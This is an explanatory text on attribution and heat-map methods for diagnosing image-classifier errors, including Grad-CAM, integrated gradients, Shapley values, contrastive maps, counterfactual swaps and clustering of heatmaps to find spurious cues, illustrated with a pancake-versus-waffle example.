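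Shapley values satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients does, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 in the image and both 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path from baseline to image. The Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

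| Method | What it measures | Finest detail | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly | one pixel | one forward and one backward run |
| SmoothGrad | the same, averaged over noisy copies | one pixel | about 50 of each |
| Integrated gradients | a pixel's share of the score difference between photograph and baseline | one pixel | 20 to 300 of each |
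| Grad-CAM | how far the features active at a position raise the score | one grid cell | one forward and part of one backward run |
| Occlusion | how far the score falls when a square covers a patch | one square | one forward run per position |
| LIME | a segment's weight in a linear formula fitted to partly hidden copies | one segment | one forward run per copy |
| Shapley values | a segment's average effect over all orders of revealing | one segment | 2^d forward runs, or fewer for an estimate |

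### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and each layer updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches. These weights are called attention. They look like a ready-made attribution map, and a method called attention rollout treats them as one. It multiplies together the attention matrices A^(l) of all the layers:

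R = Π_l ½(A^(l) + I)

The identity matrix I represents the information that passes through a layer unchanged. The formula contains no class score, so the map is the same for waffles and pancakes. Rollout can therefore suggest which patches the network used, but not which class the berries made more likely.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that have followed. Some combine attention with the class score. LeGrad, for example, uses the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights. Others hide patches and record the effect. TIS removes the patches altogether, since a transformer can process any number of them. This avoids the grey square, but it takes many runs and the maps are blocky. Input gradients, integrated gradients and LIME also work on transformers unchanged.

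Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network to draw the map. Their training target combines two standard measures of map quality, called deletion and insertion. For deletion, they blank out the N pixels one after another, starting with the brightest on the map, and average the class probability f along the way:

deletion = (1/N) Σ_k f(x with the top k pixels blanked)

A low deletion score means the pixels the map ranks highest were important to the classifier. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a high score is better. Once trained, the second network produces a pixel-level map in a single run, and its maps follow object outlines closely.

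Sharp outlines are easy to read, but some of the sharpness may come from the second network rather than the classifier, because the second network has learned from many images where important regions tend to be. Its deletion and insertion values are also weak evidence that its maps are accurate, because it was trained to do well on those measures.

### Five berries where one is enough

Cues often come in several copies, and this causes trouble for most of these methods. Suppose the pancakes have five berries on top, and any one of them is enough to add 2.6 to the waffle score. Let b_i be 1 if berry i is fully visible and 0 if it is absent. The berries then add

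2.6 × min(1, b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅)

With all five berries in view, the sum is 5, far above the point where the effect levels off. Making one berry slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so its gradient is zero. Hiding one berry completely lowers the sum to 4, and the score still doesn't change.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline without berries and fades in all five berries together. The sum reaches 1 when they are one fifth visible. The gradient for each berry is 2.6 until then and zero afterwards, so each berry gets 2.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The Shapley value is also 0.52, because the first berry to appear gets the full 2.6 and each berry comes first in a fifth of the orders.

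LIME produces a third value. If it hides each berry in half the copies and weights all copies equally, a berry affects the output only when the other four are hidden, which happens in one case in sixteen. Its attribution is therefore 2.6/16, or about 0.16. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which lowers the value further.

| Method | Attribution of each berry | Total for the five |
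|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding one berry at a time | 0 | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, no-berry baseline | 0.52 | 2.60 |
| Shapley values | 0.52 | 2.60 |
| Hiding all five together | – | 2.60 |

These numbers are all correct. Removing any one berry has no effect, but the five together add 2.6 to the score. A map that is dark over the berries therefore doesn't rule them out as a cue, and a value of 0.52 for one berry doesn't mean that the score would fall by 0.52 without it. With occlusion, trying squares of several sizes or covering all similar objects at once can reveal their joint effect.

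### Dark berries on a black baseline

Now suppose the berries are blueberries, and they do raise the waffle score. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a blueberry pixel might have a value of 0.05 and a whipped cream pixel 0.95. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline and equal average gradients, the cream pixel gets 19 times as much attribution as the blueberry pixel. The berries look nearly irrelevant on the map because they are nearly the same colour as the baseline.

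Smilkov and colleagues describe the extreme case, a black ball on a white background. If black is stored as 0, a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values can never highlight the ball. Completeness doesn't help, because it guarantees only the sum of the attributions, so the credit the ball should receive goes to other pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition because a black image contains no objects and usually scores close to zero. But black doesn't represent the absence of a dark cue. A white baseline reverses the problem, giving the blueberry pixel 19 times as much attribution as the cream pixel. A mid-grey baseline gives the two equal attribution but hides grey objects, just as any single-colour baseline hides objects of its own colour.

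Sarpong and Commey list several alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the overall colours but removes detail, so a single blueberry on cream differs clearly from its blurred version, but the middle of a large pile of blueberries doesn't. Another option is to use many training photographs as baselines and average the results, which takes more computation and compares the photograph with a typical one.

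The most informative baseline for this question is the same photograph without the berries. Pixels outside the edited area are then identical in both images and get an attribution of exactly zero, while the attributions of the pixels inside it add up to the difference between the two waffle scores. Compared with directly comparing those scores, integrated gradients only adds a way to divide the difference among the berries.

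### Randomisation checks

A map can also be bright over the berries for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Red berries on white cream have strong edges and colour, and an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, would mark them too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some attribution maps look strikingly similar to an edge detector's output, and it introduces two checks to find which methods have this problem.

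The first check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages and compared each new map with the original. The second check trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

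Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which gives crisp pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

After several stages of randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels from most negative to most positive, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black. A person who looks only at the size of the attributions could mistake the map of an untrained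 network for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the images used. In a picture with a single object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, because its map of the trained network highlighted the relevant object while its map of the random network did not. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be sensitive to the classifier, but its maps of those photographs can't be taken as evidence about the classifier.

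Developers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to produce patch-level maps, and reports that the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. Input gradients also pass, even though they give each of the five berries a value of zero.

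For the pancake photograph, it helps to compute the same map for a copy of the classifier with random weights. If the berries are just as bright in that map, their brightness in the original map is not evidence that they raised the waffle score.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at certain questions. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions, but input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete.

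The theorem also requires the class of models to include functions that behave in any given way near the photograph and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes being considered.

Under these conditions, suppose someone wants to know whether a small change to a feature would affect the score, and decides from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes", and specificity is the chance of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

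specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the map and tosses a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the redness of a berry rises from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the photograph. In one classifier, the waffle score rises by 2.6 as redness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. In another, it rises evenly by 2.6 as redness goes from 0 to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 2.6 in both, but a slightly paler berry would lower the score only in the second classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by keeping the function's behaviour near the photograph fixed and changing the function further away to give the attribution any value they like.

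The input gradient distinguishes these two classifiers, since it is 0 in the first and 2.6 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer to this question if the change is small enough. It can be wrong for large changes, such as removing the berry.

This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but trained networks might be less misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features and changed each by at most a tenth of its range. A berry covers hundreds of pixels, so these tests provide little evidence about how well a map identifies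 whole regions.

The theorem shows that complete and linear attributions don't by themselves reveal how the classifier responds to small changes to the photograph. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

It doesn't rule out finding this out by changing the photograph and running the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works. Their procedure tries n random values of a feature and reports an effect if any of them moves the output by more than a threshold ε. It never reports an effect that isn't there, and its sensitivity is

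1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

where δ is the size of the range and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give over 90%. Asking whether these berries changed this prediction is much cheaper, because it needs only one edited photograph and one more run.

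### Reading a bright region

The colours of a heat map can also mislead. Software usually stretches each map to fill the whole colour scale, so every map has a bright region, whether that region contributes 2.6 or 0.02. Many displays also drop the sign of the attributions. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gives clearer pictures for ImageNet, but it makes a region that lowers the waffle score look the same as one that raises it. In a network that grades eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions at the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, so without the signs the entire lesion would have been bright.

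It is therefore better to report a number with the map. Suppose the waffle score is 6.0 for the photograph and 0 for a grey baseline, integrated gradients from that baseline gives the berry pixels a total of +2.6, and the berries are not bright in the map when the model's weights are random. The berry region then accounts for 2.6 of the 6.0-point difference, under this method's way of dividing it. That is reasonable support for the first premise.

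Removing the berries might not lower the waffle score by 2.6, since the cream or a second cue might make up for them. The classifier might also be responding to any round red object rather than to berries in particular. A dark region elsewhere on the plate may still matter if its contribution is redundant or its colour is close to the baseline. The second premise is still open, since the berries may have raised the pancake score as well.

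## Which class score to explain when the prediction is wrong

When a classifier labels a photo of pancakes "waffles", an attribution map can explain the waffle score, the pancake score, or the margin between them. The waffle map shows which parts of the image supported the wrong answer. The pancake map shows which parts supported the right answer, and how strongly. The margin map, called a contrastive attribution, shows which parts put waffles ahead of pancakes.

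Suppose the plate also has syrup, which goes with both dishes and adds 4.0 to both scores. The berries add 3.0 to the waffle score and 0.4 to the pancake score. The smooth batter lowers the waffle score by 1.0 and raises the pancake score by 0.6. Both scores are zero for the baseline, and each score for the image is the sum of these contributions.

| Region | Waffle map | Pancake map | Margin map |
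|---|---|---|---|
| syrup | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| berries | +3.0 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| batter | −1.0 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| total | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Syrup is the brightest region on the waffle map, but removing it would leave waffle's margin over pancakes at 1.0. Removing the berries would put pancakes ahead by 1.6. The berries contribute 2.6 to the margin, which is more than its total, so the second premise holds here. The syrup still matters for other comparisons, since it probably helps to rule out salads.

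*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an ImageNet classifier that labelled a screwdriver "syringe" with a probability of 0.50, against 0.38 for "screwdriver". The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical. In a similar photograph, contrastive maps highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

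They also asked 120 students to match two maps to two easily confused labels. With a separate map for each class, students with machine learning experience were right 45% of the time and the others 40%, no better than guessing. With contrastive maps, the two groups were right 83% and 75% of the time. This shows that people can tell the contrastive maps apart, but it doesn't show that the maps are accurate.

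### Subtracting one map from another

With integrated gradients, the margin map is the waffle map minus the pancake map. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and averaging along the path preserves this:

IG_i(S_waffle − S_pancake) = IG_i(S_waffle) − IG_i(S_pancake)

Both maps must use the same baseline. By completeness, the margin map adds up to the photograph's margin minus the baseline's. If the baseline is a black image that already scores 0.3 higher for waffles than for pancakes, the map accounts for only 0.7 of the photograph's margin of 1.0.

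Input gradients, occlusion and Shapley values allow the same subtraction. It has to use the signed values, before any rescaling for display.

The subtraction fails for Grad-CAM because its last step, the ReLU, sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted the map to show only features that support the chosen class, and they expected negative pixels to belong to other classes. Suppose a patch of cream lowers the waffle score by 0.5 and the pancake score by 2.0. The patch raises the waffle score by 1.5 relative to the pancake score, but after the ReLU both maps are zero there, and so is their difference.

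Computing Grad-CAM for the margin itself fixes this, because the subtraction then comes before the ReLU. The batter's −1.6 still disappears from that map, but it shows up on a second map with the two classes swapped, or if the ReLU is left out.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer differences between classes. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves that adding the same pattern to the HiResCAM maps of all classes leaves every probability unchanged. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for a photograph but have completely different maps for the waffle class. Adding the pattern doesn't change the difference between two class maps, and the differences between one class and all the others determine that class's probability exactly.

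A network can also be trained to exploit this freedom. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) fine-tuned classifiers to produce Grad-CAM maps that highlight the edges of the image, while keeping their accuracy. Maps based on score differences were more resistant to this manipulation.

### The contrast inside a probability

Explaining the softmax probability instead of the score already brings in the other classes. If p_t is the probability of class t, its gradient is

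∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) [∇S_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇S_s], with α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t)

The bracket contains the gradient of the class's own score minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the other scores, with more weight on likelier classes. If the scores are 6.0 for waffles, 5.0 for pancakes and 3.0 for strawberry shortcake, then explaining the waffle probability puts 88% of the weight on pancakes and 12% on shortcake. When only one other class is plausible, the result is nearly the same as the margin map.

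The factor in front multiplies every value in the map. It is 0.21 here but 0.001 for a prediction with a probability of 99.9%, so the raw values can't be compared between photographs.

Wang and Wang (2022) derived this result in *Why Not Other Classes?* and extended it to Grad-CAM without the ReLU. In one of their examples, the network misclassified a photograph of a black-footed albatross, giving albatross a probability of 0.22 and northern fulmar 0.73. Blurring every region that counted against albatross on the ordinary Grad-CAM map lowered the albatross probability to 0.01, while doing the same with the contrastive map raised it to 0.84 and corrected the error.

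They repeated the test on several datasets, including Food-101, using photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%. On average, that class had 29% of the top two classes' combined probability.

| Regions left unblurred in the Food-101 photographs | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| those that count for the second class | 67% | 89% |
| those that count against it | 32% | 8.5% |

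Keeping only the regions that count against a class should lower that class's share. With regions from ordinary Grad-CAM, the share instead rose slightly, from 29% to 32%. An ordinary map can therefore mark the wrong regions as counting against a class when the alternative is a close rival.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reports similar numbers on bird photographs and finds that the method also works on vision transformers. Its maps have much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because they were drawn differently. In one photograph, the contrastive map for the top class highlighted a few spots in the background, a useful lead for someone looking for a spurious cue.

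*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the difference between explaining scores and explaining probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. Wang and Wang found large differences with 100 or 200 classes, but they only looked at photographs where a second class was a serious candidate, as is the case for many misclassified photographs.

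### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, designed a contrastive version of Grad-CAM for classes that look alike. Their main example is the blue grosbeak, which differs from another blue bird, the grandala, mainly in the colour of its wings. Grad-CAM highlights the body, which raises both scores. Finer-CAM replaces Grad-CAM's weight for feature k with

α_k = α_k^c − γ α_k^d

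where c is the class being explained, d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The method averages these weights over three similar classes, and applies the ReLU at the end.

The default γ is 0.6, which removes only part of what the classes share. In the pancake example, with pancakes as the only comparison class, syrup would keep 4.0 − 0.6 × 4.0 = 1.6 and the berries would get 2.76. γ should be 1 when the goal is to find out what decided between two classes.

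Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. Besides the deletion score, they measured the relative drop, which is how much more probability the explained class loses than the most similar class when the brightest 5% of pixels are masked. Localisation is the share of the map's brightness inside a box around the object. The table combines results from the main text and supplement of *Finer-CAM*, with Grad-CAM first and Finer-CAM second in each cell.

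| Dataset | Deletion (lower is better) | Relative drop (higher is better) | Localisation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.174 → 0.192 | – |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Cars | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.608 → 0.614 |
| FishVista | 0.037 → 0.039 | 0.177 → 0.193 | – |

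The deletion score hardly changes, which is unsurprising because it doesn't include the other classes. The relative drop improves by 9–16%, but it measures what Finer-CAM was designed to find. Localisation is a poor measure of how well a map finds spurious cues. If a classifier recognises a bird by the beach behind it, an accurate map should highlight the beach, which would lower its localisation score.

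The averages combine correct and incorrect predictions. According to the supplement, Finer-CAM often fails when the classifier is wrong, where "failure" means that the map highlights large areas outside the object. Some of those maps may accurately show a spurious cue. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well Finer-CAM explains misclassifications.

### Swapping regions between photographs

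An attribution map can only divide the score among things that are in the photograph, so it can't highlight the cause of an error when that cause is something missing, as with the waffle that was classified as pancakes because it had no berries. A counterfactual explanation can, because it describes a change that would lead to a different prediction, and that change can be adding something.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) swaps regions of a misclassified photograph until the network predicts the desired class. The replacement regions come from a second photograph that the network already assigns to that class. The network turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of features. The method tries replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, 2,401 swaps in all, and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the desired class.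 It repeats this until the prediction changes. On bird photographs, this took an average of 7.4 swaps for a random class and 5.3 for a similar one.

In one of their examples, the network classified a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird. The best swap copied in a red wing spot, which was hard to see in the original photograph. This suggests the network missed a core feature, so the example gives no reason to suspect the background.

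Some swaps make little sense, such as replacing a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) added a preference for swapping matching parts and allowed swaps to draw on several source photographs. On the same birds, the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 8% to 35%, and the number of swaps needed fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The preference could be a drawback for finding spurious cues, since berries have no matching part on a plate of plain pancakes.

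The swaps also take place inside the network, so the result doesn't correspond to any real photograph. Later methods generate a complete image. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) generates a version of the photograph that belongs to the other class and computes an attribution map by comparing the two. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) lets the user choose which region may change.

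### Choosing the comparison class

If the correct label is known, the true class is the obvious comparison, but a margin is worth computing for every class that could plausibly win. Suppose French toast scores 5.5 and the berries add only 0.2 to it. Without the berries, waffles drop to 3.0 and pancakes to 4.6, but French toast still wins with 5.3. The berries did put waffles ahead of pancakes, but removing them only changes the wrong prediction from waffles to French toast.

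Averaging over all the other classes doesn't solve this. Wang and Wang found that with 200 classes, the resulting map looks almost the same as an ordinary Grad-CAM map, because most of the classes are irrelevant. Piland and colleagues recommend the average when there are many classes and consider its similarity to Grad-CAM a strength. That makes sense if the goal is a Grad-CAM map that is hard to manipulate, but such a map would still highlight the syrup.

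The second most likely class can also be the wrong comparison, because it may refer to a different object in the image. Xie and colleagues show a photograph of a cello and a guitar, for which the most likely classes are cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036) and violin (0.021). Violin is the useful comparison for cello, even though it comes fourth. Their method groups classes that often appear together among a classifier's top predictions, then compares classes within each group. *CASE* (2025) takes the simpler approach of choosing comparison classes from the confusion matrix.

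The choice of class has a large effect on the result. When Goyal and colleagues used different photographs of the same comparison class, the best region to replace agreed 78% of the time. When they changed the comparison class, agreement fell to 42%.

*DiffCAM* (2025) compares an image with any chosen group of images, including others of the same class. Comparing the misclassified pancake image with correctly classified ones could show what is unusual about it.

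### When a region counts against the true class

The berries have a value of +0.4 on the pancake map, so they seem to support the right answer slightly. They count against pancakes on the margin map because they support waffles much more.

A second network would give the same probabilities if the berries added 3.0 less to every class score. They would then add nothing to waffles and subtract 2.6 from pancakes, so the waffle map would be dark over the berries and the pancake map strongly negative. Whether the berries "raise waffles" or "suppress pancakes" therefore doesn't affect the prediction, as long as the difference between their effects on the two scores stays at 2.6.

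Regions that count in favour of the true class are also worth checking. The batter's −1.6 on the margin map means the classifier found evidence for pancakes, but the berries outweighed it. If the batter contributed only −0.1, removing the berries would leave pancakes barely ahead. The classifier would then have a second problem, because it could hardly tell the two dishes apart by their batter.

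## From one heatmap to a named cue found across many errors

The third premise is that "berries" is the right name for the bright region and that berries appear in other pancake photographs classified as waffles. One attribution map can't establish either point. It only shows a location, and a pile of strawberries is red, has a bumpy texture and hides the batter. The classifier could be responding to any of these features, or to the bowl the berries are in.

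Singla and Feizi ran into this problem with a network feature whose heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. They used a feature attack, which alters the photograph in small steps (25 in their case) to strengthen the feature's response. The altered picture showed that the feature responds to the wires.

Other photographs can also help name the cue if they separate the candidate properties. If the map is just as bright over blueberries, the cue isn't redness. If it is just as bright over cherry tomatoes or a red napkin, "berries" is too narrow a name. A photograph of an empty bowl tests whether the cue is the bowl. The name matters for the repair, because adding strawberry-topped pancakes to the training set does little good if the cue is the bowl.

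### Comparing errors with correct answers

More examples can be found in the confusion matrix cell for pancakes classified as waffles. Errors where pancakes are classified as omelettes probably have a different cause, and including them would make the pattern harder to see.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pancake photographs, 100 of them with berries. The classifier labels 60 of the 1,000 as waffles and the rest correctly. Berries appear in 30 of the 60 errors but only 70 of the 940 correctly classified photographs, so the error rate is 30% with berries and 3.3% without. The comparison with correctly classified photographs is necessary because if half of all pancakes came with berries, half of the errors would show berries even if they had no effect.

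Even a ninefold difference doesn't show that "berries" is the right name for the cue, because cooks who add berries may also add cream, which covers the batter. If cream covers the batter in most of the 30 errors but in few of the 70 berry-topped pancakes that the classifier got right, hidden batter is at least part of the explanation. Correctly classified waffles are also worth checking, since a map that is bright over berries there means the same cue is supporting correct answers.

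When a cell has too many errors to review them all, the sample should be random, because picking the most striking maps exaggerates the pattern. A random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of missing a cue that causes 5% of the errors. People are also good at finding something that 40 pictures have in common, so it is safer to count a suspected cue again in a fresh sample.

In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) point out that ordinary explanations cover one image at a time and don't aggregate patterns that recur across images. To automate the search for these patterns, they trained a small model for each class to predict from the network's features whether the classifier would be wrong. They then drew an attribution map from that model and flagged images where this map differed from the Grad-CAM map. This flagged roughly 35–40% of each test set.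 Nobody has checked how many of those images contain a real spurious cue, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such cues are.

### Clustering heatmaps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to group the heatmaps, so that people only have to look at a few examples of each kind. They call the method spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy.

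Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. If unit j has relevance R_j, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

The shares that reach the pixels add up to the class score. SpRAy then works as follows.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
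2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it. With n maps, k is about log n.
4. Build the matrix L = D − W, where W_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D holds each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links, so the sign to look for is several eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump.
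5. Sort the maps into that many groups and look at examples from each.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One of their classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of an image as one list of numbers. Its maps for horse photographs formed four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. One of these two groups held upright photographs and the other held wide ones.

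The tag did affect the predictions. When the researchers erased it from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Erasing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network tested on the same horse photographs. Test scores did not reveal this difference, since the two classifiers had similar average precisions for horses, 80.5% and 81.6%.

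Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so finding it again served as a check on SpRAy. They also used SpRAy on the deep network and discovered a cue they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

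Both cues appear in predictable places, the tag near the bottom and the filling at the edge. SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, which is probably why one tag produced two groups. Berries can be anywhere on the plate, so their maps could end up in several groups. A group of maps that are bright in the middle could also mix berries, cream and waffle grids.

### Comparing three models region by region

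Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, also rely on position, but they start from a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a classifier depends on the same image regions as a model that predicts that attribute. It needs three models:

- the test model, which is the classifier under suspicion
- a balanced model for the same task, whose training data have the attribute spread as evenly as possible over the labels
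- an attribute model, which learns to predict the attribute from the balanced model's training images

OSCAR divides all test images into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid. For each model and image, it averages the attribution map within each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. The model's rank profile, R, consists of each region's median rank over all test images.

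Two models for faces will both rank the face above the background, so some agreement between profiles is unremarkable. OSCAR therefore fits a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the balanced model's ranks, and does the same for the attribute model. What the lines fail to predict are the residuals e, and the main result is their correlation:

ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute)

A high ρ means the test model differs from the balanced model in the same regions as the attribute model does. Each region's contribution to ρ is the product of its two standardised residuals, and these products can be drawn as a map.

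Achara and colleagues deliberately built in the shortcuts. For hair colour, they trained the test model on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, and just 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. A ResNet-50 trained this way correctly classified only 20.8% of the images in its worst group. The ranges below cover different ways of dividing the image.

| Images | Label | Attribute | ρ, ResNet-50 | ρ, InceptionV3 |
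|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | blond hair | gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lungs | sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI (brain scans) | Alzheimer's disease | sex | 0.89 | – |

Raising the share of exceptions in the training data to 40% made the correlation fall towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, as expected of a measure of shortcut use. The lower part of the face contributed most to the correlation for hair colour, while in X-rays the contributions were spread out.

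They also used the maps to correct the models without retraining, by weakening the features in suspect regions and strengthening those in regions tied to the task. For ResNet-50, accuracy in the worst-performing group of faces rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the map's values were shuffled, accuracy averaged 21.1%, which is good evidence that the map had found the right regions. The correction did little for X-rays, and InceptionV3 got slightly worse, falling from 34.6% to 33.4%.

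The significance tests are less convincing than the correlations. One of them shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions partly share their values because a ResNet-50 Grad-CAM map of an image this size has only 49 cells, fewer than there are regions in any of the grids. The p-values are therefore probably too small.

To use this method on the pancake photographs, somebody must already suspect berries and label the photographs for them. The images must also line up, as cropped faces and X-rays roughly do. Food photographs don't, so the median rank of a region would mostly show where people place the plate. Defining regions by ingredient might solve this, much as Achara and colleagues used an atlas of 95 regions for the brain scans, but they didn't try it on anything like food. The berry cue is also far weaker than the shortcuts they studied. "Berries mean waffles"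 fails for a quarter of the photographs in the constructed training set, compared with 0.5% for their rule linking hair colour and gender.

### Grouping images by what the map highlights

A different way to handle berries that move around the plate is to group images by what is under the bright region and ignore where it is. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, do this with the network's own features. The last convolutional layer gives a list of feature values F_ij for every position in the image, and Grad-CAM gives a weight W_ij, scaled so that the weights add up to one. The weighted average

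F_W = Σ_ij W_ij F_ij

mainly describes the highlighted part. Two plates with berries on opposite sides get similar values, while a plate whose map highlights the batter gets different ones.

The program reduces these lists to points in a plane and clusters them, adding clusters until the images within each are similar enough. It generates a synthetic picture of the pattern shared by each cluster. It can also split the clusters by the cells of the confusion matrix, so a user can see the patterns behind a particular type of error.

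In one case study, a classifier detected grey hair in CelebA photographs with 98% accuracy. The maps highlighted grey hair in some clusters and mouths, eyes or backgrounds in others. Accuracy was only 72% in one of the background clusters. Some of the apparent errors were due to wrong labels.

The other case used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. One cluster contained many water birds classified as land birds, with maps that highlighted the land behind them. The backgrounds in this cluster looked alike, but the birds varied. In a cluster that the classifier classified well, the birds looked alike. This suggests that the background determines the classification when the evidence from the bird is weak, just as berries do only when the shape of the batter is unclear.

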